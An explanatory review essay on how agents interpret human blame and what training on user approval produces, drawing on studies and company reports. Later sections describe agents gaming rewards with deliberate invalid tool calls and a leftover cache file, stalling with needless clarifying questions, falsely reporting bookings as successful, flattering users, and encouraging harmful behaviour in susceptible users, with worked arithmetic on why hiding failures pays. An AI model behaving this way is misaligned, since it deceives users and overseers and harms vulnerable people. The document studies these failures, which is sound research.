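Other people's reactions can also help. If five developers on the same team each reprimand the agent once, and each has an independent 30% chance of being a deflector, the probability of A is 0.88, as in the second row of the table. This works only if the developers have the same need and no shared bias. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) simulates three raters, of whom one is accurate, one is partly fooled by a deceptively attractive option, and one is erratic. The agent measures how much their ratings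 vary and gives less weight to rewards on which they disagree. This protects it from one rater's mistake, but if all three were fooled to the same degree, their ratings would agree and the agent would not discount the reward.

Outcome records such as crash reports can also reveal that a person tends to deflect blame. If the developer blames the agent even when a report shows that she caused the crash, she is more likely to be deflecting blame when there is no report.

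The agent can also ask for her reason, but the wording matters. After the five reprimands in the third row, it might ask, "Should I have checked with you first?" If she would say yes with probability 0.9 under A and 0.2 under B, a yes raises the probability of A from 0.63 to 0.89. But a developer who always deflects would surely say yes, to keep the fault with the agent. Once the agent allows for this, a yes leaves the probability at 0.63. It would be better to ask whether she wants to approve the next release, because nobody is to blame for that one yet and a yes would give her the work of approving it.

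An agent can sometimes learn what a person needs from what they do, without asking. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes how a robot can identify "critical decision points", which are situations where people with different goals would act differently. A coding agent could create one by preparing a low-risk release and offering buttons to publish it or review it. A developer who needs speed would probably publish it, while one who needs control would probably review it first.

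### Which belief should blame revise?

Briggs used the story of the missing parcel to argue that a single degree of blame gives too little information about what to change. This is partly because some causes of failure affect more tasks than others. Forgetfulness would make the robot's helper less reliable at any task, whereas a locked office would affect only deliveries there. People may form this kind of detailed judgement but reduce it to one number when answering a questionnaire about how much they blame someone.

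Recording a developer's reprimand as −1 doesn't show which belief the agent should revise. The agent might need to revise its belief that the developer wants speed, that its own tests are adequate, or that she blames fairly. The first change would affect every decision that needs her permission, the second only how the agent tests, and the third how it interprets everything she says. An agent that keeps separate probabilities for these beliefs can divide the effect of a reprimand among them.

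In the experiments in *What people learn from punishment*, people made joint inferences of this sort about an act and the authority who punished it. In the first experiment, with 358 people, punishment did much more to convince participants that an act was wrong if they believed the authority cared about justice. In the second, with 535 people, participants learned more from punishment by an ally of the person punished than from punishment by a competitor. By the same logic, an agent should give particular attention to criticism from a user who normally defends it.

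The researchers' model updates all these beliefs together. With settings fitted to the first experiment, it predicted how people in the next two experiments would change their minds about how wrong an act was, with a correlation of 0.87. A simpler rule based on how much the punishment hurt reached 0.70.

A fourth experiment tested the effect of repeated punishment. One group read that an unfamiliar act was harmful, and another read that it was harmless. Both then learned that an authority had harshly punished it on four consecutive days. Afterwards, they still differed by 2 points on a seven-point scale of wrongness. They had also come to disagree by 1.7 points about the authority's commitment to justice, although neither group had known anything about the authority at the start. A third group, which was unsure about the act but trusted the authority, ended up agreeing with the first. Although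 the participants were judging other people's punishments rather than learning from blame aimed at them, the results suggest that repeated reprimands may not correct an agent's mistaken starting beliefs.

### Robot scouts and a human commander

Agents can infer a real person's priorities from approval, at least in a game. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) had 135 students command three simulated robot scouts, which had to find a safe path across a map of 400 tiles. On the way, the scouts could pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring, and collecting resources. Each student received percentages stating how much each goal mattered. The scouts did not know these percentages and began by giving each goal 25%.

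In every round, each scout proposed a route and the student accepted or rejected it. The scouts then updated their estimate of the student's values in two steps. First, they gave more weight to goals that the accepted proposals served and less to goals that the rejected ones served. Second, they assumed that the student was trying to teach them, so they compared the three yes-or-no answers they had received with the seven other possible combinations to infer which values would have made those answers the most helpful ones to send.

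The scouts always proposed the plan they currently thought best, rather than the one whose feedback would teach them the most. Yuan and colleagues reasoned that the most informative proposals would often look strange and make people doubt the scouts. A sincere proposal also shows the commander what the scouts have misunderstood. For example, if all three scouts ignore the suspicious devices, a commander who cares about bombs can see the mistake and correct it.

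The students were in three groups of 45. The first group saw only the proposals, the second also saw a sentence about each proposal's main benefit, and the third saw the costs and the scouts' current estimates too. Yuan and colleagues compared the scouts' ranking of the goals with the true ranking, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The coefficient was 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. The advantage of explanations appeared within the first quarter of the game and lasted to the end. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant.

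These scores are modest. If no goals are tied, a coefficient of 0.2 means the scouts ordered 60% of the pairs of goals correctly, and 0.5 means 75%, while guessing would give 50%. But the scouts had very little to learn from, since students gave feedback in about 16 rounds, or fewer than 50 yes-or-no answers.

The benefit of explanations should carry over to other agents. When a coding agent writes "I'll publish now to save time", a refusal is easier to interpret because the developer is rejecting a stated reason. However, all three groups played with the same learning method, so the experiment does not show that inferring values works better than just learning which proposals people accept. The students also had an easier job than most teammates. They knew exactly what they were supposed to want, and they judged plans before anything had gone wrong. The scouts always reached their destination,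 so nobody had a failure to explain or a reason to deflect blame.

### Keeping track of trust

A developer's trust in an agent also affects what her blame means. If the agent broke two releases last week, she may snap at it over a typo today. *Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung et al., 2026) proposes that an agent should continually estimate a person's trust, expectations, comfort and satisfaction, as well as the state of the task. It would update these estimates from cues such as words, facial expressions and posture, and predict how its own actions would change them. It would have separate rewards for progress on the task and for the person's satisfaction. Such an agent might work more slowly for a while to win back trust.

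This is a proposal with a small pilot study, not a working system. In the pilot, students drove a four-legged robot either competently or incompetently, as instructed. Observers who did not know the instructions could largely tell which one a student had received (their ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with the instructions). The pilot shows that a robot's movements affect how competent it seems. It did not test whether an agent can estimate trust, or whether doing so would help the agent.

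Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent able to improve someone's state of mind can also manipulate it. An agent that only interprets blame could avoid some of this risk, because it needs an estimate of trust but not a reward for raising it.

### Needs the agent cannot represent

The agent in the worked example considered only two needs. The developer might be happy for it to publish without permission, as long as it tells her at once so that she can watch for crashes. This need, C, would lead to blame with probability 0.8, just as A does. If C is her real need and she never deflects, an agent that considers only A and B will mistakenly be 97% sure of A after five reprimands. An agent that also considered C, and gave all three needs equal odds at the start, would put A and C at 49% each and would have good reason to ask her.

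*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) found that a model with seven separate parameters described how people infer one another's motives better than simpler models that lumped together motives such as envy and guilt. A list of motives is feasible for an economic game, but *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that in open-ended work a person's goal may not be on any list written in advance.

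Language models may reduce this obstacle. Mirsky and colleagues suggest using a language model to propose interpretations of what a person wants, and a separate, explicit record to track the evidence for each interpretation and how uncertain it is. The agent would also need to notice when to look for a new interpretation. If it starts asking for approval and the developer complains just as much, A is probably wrong, and B does not explain the earlier complaints very well either.

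### Wrong assumptions about how people give feedback

An agent can consider the right needs and still misjudge how people express them. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality damaged a robot's inferences far more than the differences between kinds did when the robot knew the right one. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she has not noticed a large one further off. A robot that assumes she looked ahead will conclude that the large reward can't be worth much to her. Similarly, a developer who complains about a two-minute test may not have thought about the crash it prevents.

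The agent can also be wrong about what reactions were available. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because she could not properly evaluate the cheaper one, and a robot concludes that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the best feedback she could give for the worst and updates towards the opposite of her real goal. A user whose app offers only a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down is similarly limited. If the agent thinks she could have written a correction, it may read too much into her not doing so.

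Another risky assumption is that people are trying to teach. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that when a person and a robot share a goal, they do worse if the robot wrongly assumes she is teaching than if she is teaching and the robot takes her literally. The scouts' assumption was reasonable for students whose whole task was to guide them. It is less safe for a developer trying to get a release out, so a coding agent should probably take her literally unless it has evidence that she is teaching.

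No model of a person will ever be perfect, so it matters how quickly small errors grow. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, have both bad and good news. The bad news is that a tiny error in the model can cause a huge error in the inferred goal. To prove this, however, they had to construct a person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the robot happens to observe. The good news is that under a further assumption,

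expected squared error in the inferred goal ≤ (2 / *c*) × *D*

*D* measures how far the person's behaviour differs from the model's predictions, averaged over the situations she meets. The number *c* measures how strongly her behaviour depends on her goal. If a better model halves *D*, it also halves the limit on the error. The assumption is roughly that as one goal becomes more important to someone, she does not drop an action and later return to it. Hong and colleagues found the same encouraging pattern in simulations and in data from people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft.

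They studied people demonstrating a task, and the assumption can fail when people instead blame someone for failing at it. A developer who always deflects blame reacts the same way whatever she needs, so her *c* is zero and the formula puts no limit on how wrong the agent can be.

### Needs that change

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the person's reward parameters, θ, as fixed, but a developer may want speed before a demonstration and control once she has paying customers. If an agent adds up all her reactions, hundreds of old complaints about delay would outweigh last week's complaint about a crash.

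One remedy is to allow for change between observations. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) uses this approach to track what a teammate is currently doing. Before each update, the agent allows for the chance that the teammate has switched to something else. Applied to needs, an agent that is 97% sure its developer needs to approve changes might allow a 10% chance that her need switches between one release and the next. By the next release, its confidence is

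0.97 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.1 ≈ 0.88

After ten releases without feedback it is down to 0.55, so the agent should ask again. The 10% figure is another assumption about people. If it is too high, the agent will keep asking a developer whose needs are stable, and if it is too low, the agent will go on serving a need she no longer has.

Telling the agent about a change can also be difficult. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* points out that people's reports of their goals can be incomplete, and that people sometimes discover what they want only by reflecting on it. A developer may not know that she needs to approve database changes until an agent makes one. Her complaint is then new information for both of them, and the agent would be wrong to conclude that it had misread her all along and discard what it had learned before. Mirsky and colleagues add that an assistant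 has to distinguish lasting preferences from temporary constraints. "Publish without asking today, I'm on a plane" is approval for one day, so the agent should ask again tomorrow.

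## What behaviour results from training an agent on its users' approval?

An agent trained on its users' approval usually gets more of it. Some of the increase comes from better work, but an agent can also gain approval by avoiding risky tasks, hiding its failures or flattering people. The best evidence comes from companies' accounts of their own products. These companies can measure how very large numbers of people react, but they seldom check separately whether the agent serves those people better.

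### Learning from what developers accept

Cursor, which makes a code editor, first used this kind of training for Tab, a feature that suggests a developer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the developer accepts, −0.25 for one she rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If she accepts with probability *p*, a suggestion earns on average

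0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so Tab should show it only if *p* is above 25%. After training with a more complicated version of this reward, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before. Tab had mainly learned to leave out the ones they would have rejected.

That is a good result for autocomplete, because a developer who sees no suggestion can keep typing, but it would be worse for an agent that someone has asked to do a job.

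In 2026, Cursor described similar training for Composer, its coding agent, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). The company collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model, checks that the new version has not become worse on a set of tests, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. The speed helps because a reaction is most useful for training the version that provoked it. Earlier researchers working with logged complaints had to guess how a developer would have reacted to a different agent, whereas Cursor can release the new agent and find out.

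Cursor gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. With the improved version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays were 10.3% shorter. Jackson and colleagues report these changes without starting values or margins of error. If 60% of edits had stayed before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring the share to about 61.4%.

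The first two measures are user reactions, the same kind of evidence Cursor trains on. They show that developers objected less and kept more of the code, but they can't show whether the code had fewer unnoticed faults.

### Avoiding blame by not trying

Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor originally threw away any training example in which a tool call was invalid. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it.

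Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but training could produce them without the agent planning them. The agent often failed when it properly attempted a hard task, and the penalty made such attempts less likely. Broken calls were not penalized, so they could become more common as proper attempts declined. Cursor solved the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

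In the other failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. This failure was harder to correct because a good agent should sometimes ask clarifying questions. Cursor's monitoring showed that the agent was editing less and less, and Cursor changed the reward until the editing rate stabilised.

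Cursor has not published the rewards it used, but invented ones can show how this happens. Suppose an accepted edit earns +1, a rejected edit −2 and a question 0. If the agent's edit has a probability *p* of being right, editing earns on average

*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2

The expected score from editing, 3*p* − 2, is above 0 only if *p*, the chance of success, is more than 2/3. An agent with a 60% chance of success would therefore ask a question, even if the answer couldn't help. If the agent loses 0.5 points for each question, it should edit when 3*p* − 2 is above −0.5, or when *p* is more than 1/2.

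A penalty for asking can, on its own, make the agent too eager to edit, since it will now make edits that developers reject almost half the time. It works better if the agent also gets credit for the edit that follows a question. Suppose the developer's answer would raise the edit's chance of success from 60% to 90%. Asking and then editing earns −0.5 + 0.7 = 0.2, while editing immediately earns −0.2. If the chance is already 90%, editing immediately earns 0.7 and asking first earns only 0.2. The agent would then ask when the answer is useful and otherwise edit immediately.

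A company can also decide for itself which habits to discourage. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in simulated coding sessions, with extra rewards for clear communication and penalties for habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Cursor separately tests how the model handles ambiguous requests and whether it edits code when the user has only asked a question. These tests could show whether the model is too cautious or not cautious enough, which a single approval score could hide.

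### Why approval can reward concealment

An agent that has to attempt a difficult task can still avoid blame by hiding a failure. With the same rewards, suppose the agent has a 40% chance of success. If it always admits failure and the developer rejects the failed work, it earns on average

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−2) = −0.8

Now suppose it always reports success. The developer notices only 30% of the failures and approves the rest:

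0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × [0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × 1] = 0.46

The agent's work is no better, but its average reward has risen by 1.26 points. These figures are hypothetical.

In this example, the agent averages 0.1 points for hiding a failure and −2 for admitting one. For honesty to score higher, the developer would have to give the agent more than 0.1 points for admitting a failure, or take away more than 9 when she catches it hiding one. People who have just learned that their release is broken may not feel like rewarding the agent for telling them, and the larger penalty requires a much harsher reaction than they would have to an ordinary mistake.

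Developers' complaints in the logs show that coding agents misreport their work, but not whether training on approval is the cause. Simulations provide more direct evidence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from simulated users. In one task, the users wanted to book something such as a flight, but the agent's booking tool returned an error. The users could not see the error and tended to react badly if the agent mentioned it.

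The agent learned to tell users falsely that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried to book, or to discourage users from travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the agent no longer learned to lie about the booking, but it did learn to talk users out of the trip. That is probably harder to detect, because a warning about the weather can be good advice.

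Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users judge the work. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but a developer who needs working software will object, and Cursor can treat the objection as a bug report. The argument is good when developers can see the failure. It is weaker for the booking agent, because a customer might thank it and discover at the airport a month later that there is no ticket. Developers could see the needless questions, but even there Jackson and colleagues credit their own monitoring with catching the problem.

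Companies can also catch cheating in simulations if they check more than the score. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training a later version on artificial tasks, such as rebuilding a feature deleted from a program. In one case, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. Cursor found such workarounds with monitoring tools, without relying on user complaints.

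Another remedy is to ask for feedback after people know how things turned out. *RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the agent. In simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, this led to better outcomes for users than immediate feedback did, and users remained highly satisfied.

In the example above, suppose hindsight lets the developer notice 90% of failures instead of 30%. Always reporting success now earns 0.4 + 0.6 × [0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 1] = −0.62 points on average. The agent would do better to ask for help, at a penalty of 0.5 points. But hiding failures still earns slightly more than admitting them, so the developer would also have to penalize an admitted failure less than a hidden one.

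Simulated hindsight depends on accurate predictions, and the researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss the effects of long, complicated processes. Waiting for the real outcome avoids this problem but conflicts with rapid training. If an app crashes a week after an edit, Cursor may already have released more than 30 newer versions of the agent that made it.

Jackson and colleagues expect this tension to grow as agents work for hours without supervision. Feedback will arrive less often, but it will be clearer because users will judge a finished result. It will also be harder to trace to a particular step, since one mistake hardly changes the final reward in a session with hundreds of tool calls. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore inserted a short hint where the model had made a mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model to act without the hint as it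 would have with it. This resembles training on a user's next message, except that the company supplies the correction.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Two studies from Meta measured the effects of approval on a larger scale. Both concern chat more than teamwork, and many of the conversations had no shared task that could succeed or fail. But they show what a model learns when people's reactions are rare and brief.

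Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained the Meta AI chatbot to attract heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. Messages without a heart served as negative examples. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for predicted hearts.

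| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The two versions trained on hearts had similar drops in safety scores, and each asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues consider the weight of 0.1 a reasonable compromise.

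The goodbyes appeared because people often give a heart as they leave a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The reward model learned this association without learning the reason for it. One of the trained chatbots answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat, and the version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when a user's messages made no sense.

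Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the number of hearts, but Han and colleagues had not trained those versions to attract hearts. A signal that is useful for comparing chatbots can stop being useful once a company trains on it, because training rewards any behaviour that raises the signal, including pointless farewells. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals.

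*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It reports four biases in reward models trained on user reactions. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and then approved the final answer, so the reward model favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict approval from the activity alone. The reward model also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

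The first bias discourages clarifying questions, whereas Composer learned to ask too many. The difference makes sense if a thumbs-up earns 1 point and everything else earns 0. Even an answer with a 10% chance of approval then averages 0.1 points, while a question scores 0, so training favours answering. Composer could lose points for a bad edit, which made a question the safer choice. So whether training on approval makes an agent reckless or timid depends partly on how its designers score rejection and silence.

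Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public increased engagement, a measure of how much people used the product. The exception was version 12, which lowered engagement among people who used the characters by 2.9% in the live test. A reward model trained on user conversations had rated its responses higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but one trained on Meta's internal conversations did so in only 43.7%. This disagreement was a warning that version 12 had learned to score well on the first reward model.

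After this failure, Nie and colleagues stopped training directly on predicted user reactions. They kept the preferences of trained annotators as the main reward and used predicted reactions only to help rank candidate responses. A model writes several responses, the reward models score them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. This limits how far each round of training can go wrong, because predicted approval only affects the choice among responses that the model already produces.

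Ranking is not a complete defence, however. Han and colleagues also trained their chatbot by choosing the best of four responses, but they did this for about 10,000 steps and still got the goodbyes. The weight given to approval and the number of times a company repeats the process probably matter as much as the ranking.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of this kind occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they liked to hear at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. It went along with people's doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

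OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including new uses of memory, fresher data, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

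Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. Changes that are harmless individually can still produce flattery together, even if their effects simply add up. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.12 points higher. Adding either signal alone leaves the honest answer 0.08 points ahead, but adding both puts the flattering one 0.04 points ahead. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with and without the thumbs data, so it is unclear how much of the change in behaviour the data caused.

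User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version, and most of OpenAI's other tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

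A trial that measures approval is poorly suited to catching a fault caused by training on approval. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the trial too. Cursor's A/B test has the same weakness, although a developer who keeps an edit has some stake in whether it works. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over problems such as deception or an unreliable personality, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is also feedback given in hindsight.

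Real users helped to expose the problem, as Jackson and colleagues would expect. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days before concluding that the model was not behaving as intended. But the flattery was easy to notice and reached a great many people. Behaviour that an agent shows to only a few users would be much harder to spot.

### Finding the users who are easiest to please

To test whether training on approval can produce such behaviour, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation, in which a chatbot talked to people with problems such as a temptation to use drugs. Most users gave better feedback for sound advice, but a susceptible minority gave better feedback when the chatbot encouraged them to give in to temptation. The chatbot could tell the groups apart using background notes about each user's personality.

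Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while continuing to give the others appropriate advice. The notes described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without that description. The average approval it could earn was

0.98 × approval from other users + 0.02 × approval from susceptible users

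If the chatbot had to give everyone the same advice, it would get the most approval by pleasing the 98%. But it could treat the two groups differently, so it could gain approval from the 2% without losing any from the rest.

The easiest user to please in a workplace might be a developer who never checks the agent's work. An agent that recognised her could hide its failures from her but report them to her colleagues. Williams and colleagues did not test this, but it would combine two behaviours they found separately.

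The training method may have helped such a small group have so much influence. Williams and colleagues collected 160 conversations in each round and trained only on the ten with the highest rewards and the ten with the lowest, according to *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026). Two per cent of 160 is about three conversations, which would make up 30% of the positive examples if all three were among the ten with the highest rewards.

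Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change when 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety examples did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. But the examples did improve the model's results on the standard tests, so a company that relied on those tests might think it had solved the problem.

Williams and colleagues also found harmful behaviour after training Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the original Llama model. Eshuijs and colleagues later trained 11 models on adapted versions of three of the simulations, using a method that compares several responses to the same message. Half of their simulated users were susceptible, so they did not test whether 2% is enough.

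The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated susceptible users than others. This gap shrank with model size in the therapy simulation (correlation −0.84), but grew with size when users asked for advice about trying something harmful for the first time (0.81) or asked about politics (0.72). The therapy chatbot received notes identifying vulnerable users. In the other two simulations, the chatbots had to infer vulnerability from how people wrote, which larger models may be better at. Further experiments confirmed that such differences between the simulations contributed to the reversal.

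In the therapy simulation, models could also earn high ratings with safe replies, for example by improving their tone or responding more personally. The larger models generally earned high ratings with much less harmful advice. An agent trained on approval need not manipulate people if it can find an honest way to please them.

None of these experiments used real users. Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly releasing such models to the public would be expensive and possibly unethical. They argue that their result matters as long as a small fraction of real people give feedback like the susceptible users in their simulation, which seems likely. However, the simulation supplied a rating for every conversation, whereas Meta's users put a heart on only one message in a thousand. With so little feedback from a small minority of users, a real product might learn to target them much more slowly,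 or not at all.

Some users may also mislead an agent on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback was enough to make a model spread false information to other users. The attackers only needed to be able to rate the model's responses.
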